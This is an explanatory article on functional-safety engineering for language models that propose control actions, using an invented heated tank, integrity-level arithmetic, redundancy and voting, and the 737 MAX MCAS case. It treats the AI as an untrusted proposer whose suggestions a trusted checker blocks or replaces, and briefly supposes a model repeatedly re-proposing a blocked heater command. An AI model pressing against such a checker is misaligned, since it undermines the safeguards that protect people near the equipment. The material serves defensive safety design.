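# Functional-safety design patterns for controlling actions proposed by AI systems

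## Functional safety and the problem of an AI that proposes actions

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps machines, plants, vehicles and aircraft safe when parts of their control systems fail. It covers protection that has to act at the right moment. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the field's central standard, uses an electric motor as an example in a basic guide (IEC, 2004). A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the current before the motor overheats counts as functional safety. Special insulation that tolerates the heat protects against the same danger but does not count, because it doesn't have to act. Much of the discipline consists of ways to justify the belief that protection like the sensor and its switch will work when needed.

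The central standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in 1998, and its current edition dates from 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and process plants, machinery, cars and railways also have their own related standards. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, that many engineers in the 1980s doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. They understood hardwired relays better, and a software fault could stay hidden for a long time before some operating condition triggered it. Learned models raise the same concern more acutely, and researchers have already begun letting language models choose settings for heaters and fans.

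### The vocabulary, on an invented tank

A heated mixing tank can serve as an example; the tank and all its figures are invented. Its liquid must never exceed 95 °C, because hotter liquid can boil over and scald anyone nearby. The tank has an electric heater, an inlet valve and a mixer. A language model receives the sensor readings and the production schedule and outputs a suggested action, such as "heater to 80 percent".

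| Property | Value | What it means for the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Heating at full power | 0.2 °C per second | 12 °C in a minute |
| Interval between the controller's samples | 5 seconds | Up to 1 °C of warming between two readings |
| Time the power switch takes to open | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 1 °C more after the command to cut power |
| Residual heat once the power is off | 1 °C | The temperature still climbs with the heater dead |
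| Sensor error | Up to 1 °C | A reading of 90 °C can mean 91 °C |

In IEC 61508 terms, the tank with its heater, valve and mixer is the equipment under control, and whatever steers it in normal operation is its control system. Lundteigen excludes safety systems from the equipment under control because engineers add them only after assessing the hazards.

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, in this case liquid above 95 °C. Lundteigen defines it more loosely as a potential source of harm, which would make the liquid itself the hazard at any temperature. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes a hazard as a state from which an accident follows if the surroundings are unfavourable, for example if somebody is standing beside the tank when it boils over. This definition is more useful for control because a sensor can measure a state.

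Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it is. For the tank, that means how often the liquid overheats and hurts someone, and how badly. According to Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, engineers first assess the risk from the equipment and its control system before counting any countermeasures. They then compare it with the tolerable risk, which is the level a society accepts in a given context and is never zero.

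A safety function is a specified action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard threatens. IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel in which a named valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. This statement includes a trigger, an action, a time limit and the event to prevent. The equivalent for the tank would be that when the measured temperature reaches a trip point, the power switch shall open within 5 seconds, so that the liquid never exceeds 95 °C. The trip point must be far enough below 95 °C to allow for the delays and errors in the table.

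The tank is an easy case because its safe state only requires that the heater has no power and the liquid is at or below the limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes passive protective actions of this kind from active ones. HSE's *Control systems* notes that some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling, to maintain a safe state, so protection also depends on the water and electricity supplies.

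A demand is an occasion when the safety function is needed. The command "heater to 80 percent" places a demand on the safety function at 94 °C but not at 60 °C.

### Trusting the safety function without trusting the controller

Under IEC 61508, engineers accept that the ordinary control system will sometimes fail. They estimate how often its failures could lead to harm, decide what frequency of harm is tolerable, and add safety functions to reduce the risk to that level. They justify trust in those functions separately. As the IEC guide explains, hazard analysis determines what each function must do, and risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it. The standard grades this required reliability in four safety integrity levels.

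The arithmetic for a rarely needed function is a single multiplication:

frequency of the hazardous event = demand rate × probability that the function fails on demand

Suppose the tank's control system would overheat the liquid once a year if nothing intervened. A power cut-off that fails once in 200 demands reduces this to about once in 200 years, a risk reduction factor of 200. The designers have to show that the cut-off is reliable, but they need only a rough estimate of how often the control system fails.

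The division applies only under certain conditions. Under HSE's guidance, if an operator relies on a control system to fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), it counts as a safety-related system and the full development rules apply. A control system outside those rules must be "independent and separate" from the safety-related one if its failure could increase the number of demands on that system. If the tank's cut-off reads the same thermometer as the controller, a drifting sensor can give both a wrong reading. This is a common-cause failure, and the multiplication above no longer applies.

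Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System ...*, a support page from an automation supplier, summarises the IEC 61508 clause on keeping an ordinary controller outside the safety rules. Engineers must identify all of the controller's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and demonstrate that it fails no more often than they assumed. Both tasks are routine for a conventional temperature loop but hard for a language model, because its possible failures are as varied as its possible answers.

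How often the model proposes actions also matters. If the model in the example proposed a heater setting at every 5-second sample, it would make about 6.3 million proposals a year. If only one in a million were dangerous, the protection would face about six demands a year. HSE sets the boundary between low and high demand at one a year, and above it engineers use dangerous failures per hour instead of the simple multiplication. A model that rarely proposes a dangerous action can therefore still place its safety function in the more exacting high-demand category.

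### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of failure and treat them differently. One kind, random hardware failure, comes from physical degradation. The contacts of the tank's power switch erode a little each time they break the current, and eventually they weld shut. No one can predict when, but records from many similar switches give a usable failure rate, and a second switch in series or a regular test reduces the danger.

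A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. For example, a programmer might make the tank's logic reuse the last good reading when the sensor drops out. Every dropout during heating would then leave the controller acting on an old reading, on this tank and on every copy of it. A second controller with the same program would make the same error at the same moment. HSE therefore recommends reliable hardware, redundancy and testing against random failures, but a properly managed development process, independence and diversity (channels that work on different principles) against systematic ones.

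According to IEC's 2022 overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but complex systems later forced them to take systematic failures more seriously. The overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. Specification errors were the primary cause in 44 percent of them, design and implementation in 15 percent, and installation and commissioning in 6 percent, so about two thirds of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning caused another 20 percent. The sample is too small to give the exact shares much weight, but the large share of specification errors is directly relevant to AI, because a checker with the wrong limit in its specification will enforce that limit even when it works as designed.

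A bad suggestion from a language model fits neither category neatly. No part wears out, so engineers cannot derive a failure rate from records of ageing parts. The failure looks systematic because its cause lies in the training data, the prompt and the model's design. But the same conditions may not reproduce it, because developers usually build randomness into the outputs of these models. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies mention this randomness when they define a language model in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the model may still respond differently to two nearly identical situations.

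### A model that proposes and something else that decides

Most designs address this problem by giving the model no direct control of the equipment. The model is a proposer, an untrusted component that suggests the next action. A checker, a trusted component, permits, blocks, replaces or alters the suggestion before it takes effect. When the model suggests "heater to 80 percent", the heater setting stays the same until the checker has processed the suggestion.

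Plants have long used checkers called interlocks. HSE describes them as preventing a control action that might start a hazard, whether the action comes from an operator or from the process control system. A trip acts later, when it detects that the plant has moved past a set point and forces it back to a safe state. On the tank, an interlock would block the command for 80 percent at 94 °C, and a trip would cut the power at the trip point regardless of who or what had given the command. The new element is the AI proposing the actions. When actions came only from an operator or a conventional controller, an interlock designer could list the plausible errors.

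Laboratory systems of this kind already exist. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model sets the power of two heaters on a bench-top temperature rig. One software agent proposes a setting, a simulation of the rig predicts the result, and a validation agent checks the prediction against rules. If the predicted result breaks a limit, the validation agent reports the violation and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, control passes to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator. The model held the temperature about as well as a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller, but it sometimes failed to follow instructions and used crude approximations of the heating equations.

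This is close to the invented tank, and a safety argument for it would still need much more. The validation agent judges a simulated future, so it may not catch an error in the simulation. The human at the end of the chain is also a weak last resort. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action in one demand out of ten, and in one out of a hundred at best. Vyas and Mercangöz call their work preliminary and do not offer it as a certified safety design.

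Other researchers have built variations. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), a language model receives the current, ambient and target temperatures of a greenhouse in its prompt and must return a heater duty cycle and a fan setting. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applies the idea to industrial plants with a fault. Agents propose corrective actions, and a separate validation step decides whether they are safe before they are carried out. Proposers vary widely in quality. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a small model without task-specific training reached only 39.5 percent accuracy on a thermal control task, even with a second agent sending faulty answers back for correction. That model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so its accuracy doesn't indicate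 how a leading model would perform. The result does show that rejecting faulty answers and retrying is not always enough to make up for a poor proposer.

Industrial practice is more cautious than laboratory work. CISA and its partners map AI uses onto the Purdue Model, a common scheme that ranks plant systems from field devices at level 0 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A language model that sets a heater's power would be controlling a device at level 0.

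### Three uses of AI in functional safety

The safety argument that designers must make depends on where the model sits in the system. The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three cases.

In the first case, AI performs part of a safety function. For example, a neural network might watch the tank through a camera and decide when to cut the power. In the second, a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls. Here the language model runs the heater, and a simple cut-off with no learned parts enforces the 95 °C limit. In the third, engineers use AI to help design or develop a safety function, for instance to draft the cut-off's program, and the finished plant need not run any AI.

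The first use is the hardest to defend. TR 5469 acknowledges that engineers struggle to explain why a learned function behaves as it does and to guarantee its performance. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, attributes the difficulty to the form of safety arguments, which traditionally depend on proving that a system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe throughout.

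The second use, which is the main concern from here on, requires no such proof about the model. Safety depends instead on the checker and on whoever decides what it should forbid. Three questions follow. The first is which patterns can constrain an untrusted proposer. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, take three from a draft of TR 5469: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that confines the model to safe actions, and several learned models whose outputs a voter combines. The second question is which tests, proofs and failure rates engineers can use to show that a pattern works. The third is where the patterns fail, because each relies on assumptions about sensors, timing and independence that a learned proposer may violate in ways its designers did not foresee.

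## Integrity levels and what they measure

Before putting a checker between the language model and the tank's heater, a designer needs to know how dependable the checker must be. Safety engineers state this requirement as an integrity level, a grade on a short scale. Different industries have their own scales, and the letters in aviation run in the opposite direction from those in machinery and cars.

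| Scale | Standard and field | Least to most demanding | What designers assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | IEC 61508, all industries | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much risk the function has to remove |
| Performance level (PL) | ISO 13849-1, machinery | a, b, c, d, e | Severity of injury, exposure, chance of avoiding harm |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | ISO 26262, road vehicles | A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure, controllability by the driver |
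| Development assurance level (DAL) | ARP4754A and related guidance, civil aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft |

Omron reprints the IEC's 2005 answers to common questions about safety integrity levels. According to *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, each of the four levels corresponds to a target range for the likelihood that a safety function will fail. IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for any particular application (*How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*). Designers work out the level from the risk, so identical cut-offs on two different tanks can need different levels.

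### Failure bands and demand modes

The SIL scale rates low-demand functions by average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) and all others by dangerous failures per hour, with separate bands for each. The SIL bands below come from a reference poster by the instrument maker PR electronics, and the PL bands come from *Safety Architecture Definition*, an online engineering reference.

| SIL | PFDavg (low-demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous mode) | Approximate PL |
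|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b (from 3 × 10⁻⁶ up), c (below it) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |

Each step up the SIL scale cuts the permitted failures by a factor of ten. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, describes SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands, or one in a million hours (about 114 years). HSE's limit for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, is the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows.

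The PL scale has only an hourly measure because machine guards and emergency stops tend to act often. Machine builders can also use SILs under a separate standard, IEC 62061, last amended in March 2026 (IEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). The table matches the two scales by the hourly figure only, since the two machinery standards calculate it by different methods.

Low demand is a separate mode because faults can stay hidden. The contacts of the tank's power switch could weld shut, and nobody would notice until the next test or the next demand. If demands are rare, the important quantity is the chance that one arrives while such a fault is present. If demands come more often than tests, a demand follows nearly every dangerous fault before a test can find it, so the tank overheats about as often as the cut-off fails. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level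 Is Determined?* therefore equates the hazard rate in high-demand mode with the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

The process-safety consultancy Kenexis argues in its podcast that the usual boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode, one demand a year, is technically wrong and that test frequency should decide the mode. On this view, a cut-off that faces six demands a year but passes a test every week would still be a low-demand function. Most reference tables keep the once-a-year boundary, which is easy to apply.

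### The tank's level

Suppose the designers expect one unsafe heater command every two years, and will tolerate the liquid overheating 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the required probability of failure on demand:

0.001 per year ÷ 0.5 per year = 0.002

The cut-off may fail in at most one of 500 demands, which lies in the SIL 2 band. The designers should specify this number as well as the level, because a cut-off that fails in 0.8 percent of demands is also within SIL 2, but the tank would then overheat 0.004 times a year, four times the tolerable rate.

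The demand rate is the harder of the two inputs to justify. If the model proposes a setting every 5 seconds, one unsafe command in two years means one in about 12.6 million proposals. If it sent six unsafe commands a year, the cut-off would be in high-demand mode, and the tolerable rate would become a limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is still in the SIL 2 range but close to the boundary with SIL 3.

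Engineers often count other safeguards before they set the target. *IEC 61508:2010*, an online summary of the standard, lists layer of protection analysis among the methods for setting a SIL. It multiplies the demand rate by the failure probability of each existing safeguard. Suppose an operator also watches the tank, and the designers use HSE's typical assumption that the operator fails in one case in ten. The cut-off then faces only 0.05 demands a year, may fail in 2 percent of them, and needs only SIL 1. If the operator in fact never reacts in time, the tank will overheat once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000.

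### Levels from graphs and severity classes

When no one can estimate the rates, designers can use a risk graph, a decision tree whose answers lead to an integrity level. The glossary entry *SIL (Safety Integrity Level)*, from the software company itemis, lists the usual factors: how serious the harm could be, how long people spend in the danger zone, whether they can avert the hazard, and how likely it is to occur.

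The basic graph for machinery has three questions with two answers each. A scald could be serious, the operator is seldom close to the tank, and someone standing there when it boils over could hardly avoid the liquid. These answers lead to PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2 and agrees with the calculation above. If the designers decided that a person could usually step back in time, the result would be PL c and the requirement would fall to SIL 1, the same one-level drop that an optimistic assumption about human reactions caused in the calculation.

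In cars, the analyst rates the severity of the possible injury from S0 to S3, the exposure to the driving situation from E0 to E4, and the controllability from C0 to C3. Controllability depends on how many drivers could avoid the harm. Steering that locks at speed could kill, driving at speed is part of almost every trip, and few drivers could cope, so this hazard gets the highest ratings and ASIL D. If at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, the level would be ASIL C, and at 99 percent it would be ASIL B. Hazards with low enough ratings get the label QM instead of an ASIL, which means ordinary quality management is sufficient.

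Aviation starts from how a failure condition would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The usual scheme for large airliners is as follows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
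| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a development assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorous the development process must be, while aircraft designers state failure rates per operating hour for failure conditions as a separate requirement. Each function has its own DAL, from which designers derive levels for the hardware and software items that carry it out.

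A DAL therefore has no failure rate to look up in the SIL table. ISO 26262 does set hardware failure targets for ASILs, but they don't match the SIL bands. ASIL B and ASIL C have the same target, 10⁻⁷ per hour, and differ in their other requirements. The target for ASIL D, below 10⁻⁸ per hour, falls in the SIL 4 band, although engineers usually rank ASIL D beside SIL 3. An ASIL also includes an explicit rating of the driver's ability to cope, whereas in aviation the crew's ability to cope is one factor in the severity class. A supplier who converts a car component's ASIL into a SIL carries over assumptions about drivers that may have no equivalent in a chemical plant.

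### A failure rate and a standard of development

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits random hardware failure with numerical bands, and it sets how rigorously developers must work to guard against systematic failure, which has no usable rate. The tables in IEC 61508 grade design and testing techniques by SIL, and assessors must be more independent of the developers at higher levels.

Suppose the tank's cut-off has two reliable switches in series and a calculated failure probability of 0.0005, but someone typed the trip point as 99 °C instead of 90 °C. The hardware calculation is still correct, but the liquid passes 95 °C on every demand. A third switch would make no difference. A reviewer comparing the program with its specification, or a tester who heats the sensor to 90 °C, would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

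Because of the same division, a learned model cannot simply be assigned its own integrity level. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components and no agreed way to demonstrate assurance. They mention one team that claimed in 2020 to have determined such rates for a safety-critical aviation application, but the team withheld the details of its method from the public, so other engineers cannot check the claim or apply the method to another model.

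### What a level applies to

Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that a SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a product. When a relay, sensor or controller is advertised as "SIL 2", this is shorthand for saying that it can support safety functions up to SIL 2. Engineers sometimes call this its claim limit. The manufacturer can justify the limit either by meeting the standard's design requirements against systematic faults or by showing a sufficient record of use.

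A function made of three such parts may be inadequate even if each part's claim is valid. If the tank's sensor, logic unit and power switch each fail on one demand in 1,000, the complete cut-off fails on about three in 1,000. That rate is within the SIL 2 band but above the target of 0.002.

The draft third edition of the standard's first part keeps this principle. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which gives the draft's scope, rules out a final SIL statement for part of a safety function. A note in the draft allows the SIL concept to cover the hardware that runs AI algorithms. A manufacturer could thus make a legitimate SIL claim for a processor, but that claim would not cover the outputs of the neural network running on it.

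A benchmark score is no substitute for an integrity level either. Suppose the tank's language model gives the right heater setting on 99.8 percent of the questions in a test set. Its error rate of 0.002 equals the cut-off's required failure probability, but the cut-off's figure is a fraction of demands, the rare occasions when the heater has to lose power. The benchmark figure is a fraction of questions that someone chose, most of them probably about ordinary operation, and a harmlessly low heater setting counts the same as a dangerously high one.

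The model's errors enter the calculation as demands on the cut-off. An error rate of 0.2 percent would mean about 12,600 wrong proposals a year, but the score does not measure how many would be dangerous. The score could support an estimate of the demand rate only if the test set represented the tank's real operating conditions and the scoring separated dangerous errors from harmless ones.

### The 737 MAX and a wrong hazard class

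All of these methods depend on a judgement about what happens after a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS is conventional software with no AI in it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes the original design. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS would act again after 5 seconds if the reading stayed high.

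Boeing classed an uncommanded MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It had tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. The test did not include the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the same fault also made the control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews in both accidents, and the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

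*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), examined the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it would move it only slightly more than 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to counter. The 4-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

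Boeing also judged several erroneous activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim after each. On the Lion Air accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. A similar assumption would be risky with a language model, which might keep proposing a blocked heater command every few seconds.

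The hazard class affected how closely engineers examined the design. Because the condition was classed only as "major", Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis, which traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes, or a failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each possible failure. Either could have drawn attention to the dependence on one sensor. JATR found that MCAS had no sensor comparison or authority limit to contain the effects of a fault. FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

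Even where Boeing used the stricter class "hazardous", which permitted a probability of 10⁻⁷, the system itself could have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. This was because Boeing assigned a probability of 10⁻³ to the aircraft being in the relevant part of its flight envelope. JATR considered this a non-standard use of guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

The assessment also did not keep up with changes to the design. Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and later added low-speed values to its software. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case.

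Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with federal requirements and guidance, according to the NTSB, and Boeing used them on all its models. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports. A higher class would not by itself have guaranteed a better design, but it would have required much more analysis, and US fail-safe principles do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that, during the later redesign, Boeing wrote a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the aircraft and for individual systems fitted together, and how an analysis of single and multiple failures verified them.

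JATR members recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard for which crew action is a key safeguard and ask whether it could be catastrophic. The equivalent check for the tank is to recalculate without credit for the operator. The permitted failure probability of the cut-off then falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and the required level returns from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

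## Safety categories, redundancy and voting

Machinery designers use a safety category to specify what happens when a single part fails, such as the one sensor that MCAS relied on. An integrity level doesn't specify this. According to the ISO 13849-1 definition quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, a category classifies the safety-related parts of a control system by their resistance to faults and their behaviour after a fault. The standard has five categories: B, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

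### What one fault does

Designers could build the tank's heater cut-off to any of the five categories. In each row below, one part has failed dangerously, such as a power switch whose contacts have welded shut.

| Category | The tank's cut-off | After one dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | One thermometer, one logic unit and one power switch, all suited to the heat and the load | The heater stays on, and nothing reveals the fault |
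| 1 | The same circuit, built from parts with a long record in safety use | The same result, but the fault is less likely |
| 2 | The same circuit, plus a tester that regularly opens the switch and checks that the current stops | The heater stays on if a demand comes before the next test |
| 3 | Two complete channels with two switches in series | The other channel cuts the power, and monitoring finds many faults but not all |
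| 4 | Two channels with much more thorough monitoring | The other channel cuts the power, and the fault shows up by the next demand or a build-up of hidden faults still leaves the tank protected |

The categories come from an older European standard, EN 954-1. Creasol, an electronics firm, reproduces a table from the standard. According to the table, a fault in category 1 can have the same effect as one in category B but is less likely. From category 2 upwards, safety depends mainly on the structure of the circuit.

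For category 2, ISO 13849-1 normally calls for at least 100 tests per demand. If the language model sent the tank six unsafe heater commands a year, the tester would have to open the switch 600 times, or almost twice a day. Each test under load would also wear the contacts a little.

Categories 3 and 4 differ in how they handle a second fault. The manual for Mitsubishi Electric's *MELSEC iQ-R Series* controllers summarises category 3 as requiring detection of a single fault "whenever reasonably practicable". One of the tank's two switches could therefore weld shut and stay unnoticed for months. If the other then welded too, the cut-off would fail. Category 4 removes most of this risk.

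### From a category to a performance level

At first, machine builders specified only the category. The 2006 revision of ISO 13849-1 added an estimate of the probability of failure, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). The current edition (ISO, 2023) relates each category to three other properties of the circuit.

Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, defines the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) as the mean time to failure counting only dangerous failures. Designers calculate it for each channel, which is a complete path from sensor to switch. A channel with 2 dangerous failures per million hours has an MTTFD of 500,000 hours, or 57 years. At a constant failure rate, about 1.7 percent of such channels would fail dangerously in the first year, so the 57 years is not a service life. The standard's bands are low (3 to 10 years), medium (10 to 30) and high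 (30 to 100).

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. A circuit that checks whether the heater current has stopped will detect a welded switch but not a thermometer that reads 5 °C too low. At 90 percent coverage, 0.2 of the 2 dangerous failures per million hours go undetected. Coverage below 60 percent counts as none, 60 to 90 percent as low, 90 to 99 percent as medium and anything higher as high.

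The common-cause score comes from a 100-point checklist, and a design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65. Designers earn 15 points for separating the signal paths, 20 for using different technologies and 25 for protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference. Other items make up the rest. A design with two identical channels and their cables in one duct could lose the points for separation and diversity and still pass with 65 if it earned all the others.

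If the design passes, a simplified table in the standard gives the performance level.

| MTTFD of each channel | Cat. B, no coverage | Cat. 1, no coverage | Cat. 2, low | Cat. 2, medium | Cat. 3, low | Cat. 3, medium | Cat. 4, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | a | – | a | b | b | c | – |
| Medium | b | – | b | c | c | d | – |
| High | – | c | c | d | d | d | e |

The tank needs PL d, so an untested single channel is not enough, however reliable its parts. With medium diagnostic coverage, a single channel with high MTTFD would be enough, as would two channels with medium MTTFD. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) works through a harder case, a category 4, PL e paper-cutting guillotine whose control logic uses diverse redundancy.

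### How many channels must work

Process engineers call the same structures "M out of N", written MooN, meaning that M of the function's N channels must work. The function can survive N minus M dangerous hardware faults, and this number is its hardware fault tolerance. A single channel is 1oo1 and tolerates none. In a 1oo2 arrangement, either of the tank's two channels can cut the power, so the function still works if one fails.

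The drawback of 1oo2 is false trips, because one thermometer that drifts high is enough to stop production. A 2oo3 arrangement cuts the power when two of three channels read too hot. Like 1oo2, it tolerates one dangerous fault, but it also tolerates one false alarm.

Suppose one channel suffers 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, and technicians test it once a year (8,760 hours). A failure can occur at any time in the year, so on average it lasts half a year before the test finds it:

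PFDavg = λT ÷ 2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The result is within the SIL 2 band but more than four times the tank's target of 0.002.

If two such channels fail independently, the average probability that both are out of action is (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.0001. This is slightly higher than the square of 0.0088 because undetected faults accumulate in both channels until the same test date, so both are most likely to be out of action together late in the year.

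In practice, the two channels will also have some common-cause failures, for example when steam gets into a shared cable duct. Engineers call the fraction of a channel's failures that are shared in this way the beta factor, β. With β at 5 percent:

PFDavg = ((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0005

| Arrangement | Hardware fault tolerance | PFDavg if channels are independent | PFDavg with 5 percent shared failures |
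|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 1oo3 | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |

Shared failures make up more than four fifths of the 1oo2 result, so adding a third channel, also able to cut the power by itself, would barely improve it. Either cutting β from 5 to 2 percent or testing twice a year would roughly halve the result. A draft ISO technical report on machinery includes β in its models of one-channel and two-channel circuits.

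### Programs written separately, with the same mistakes

The beta factor is practical for switches and cables because engineers have long experience of what makes them fail together. It is harder to apply to software because every copy of a program has the same mistakes. N-version programming is meant to solve this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification, running the programs in parallel and using the majority output. Its predicted benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

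In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

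Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities also failed together. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision they had to use.

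The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson noted that the result might not extend to other programs. They also pointed out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group produced several of the common faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they defended the study against criticism from supporters of N-version programming.

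Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their key idea as variation in difficulty: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. For two programs written independently,

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

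The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers never communicated.

Suppose 1 percent of the tank's operating situations are hard, and each program fails only in hard situations, and in half of them. Each program then fails in 0.5 percent of all situations. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 40,000 situations, but here they do so once in 400. Voting among three programs brings no benefit, because the chance that at least two are wrong on a hard input is still one half. If each program failed on more than half of the hard inputs, voting would be less reliable than using a single program.

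In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, the programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

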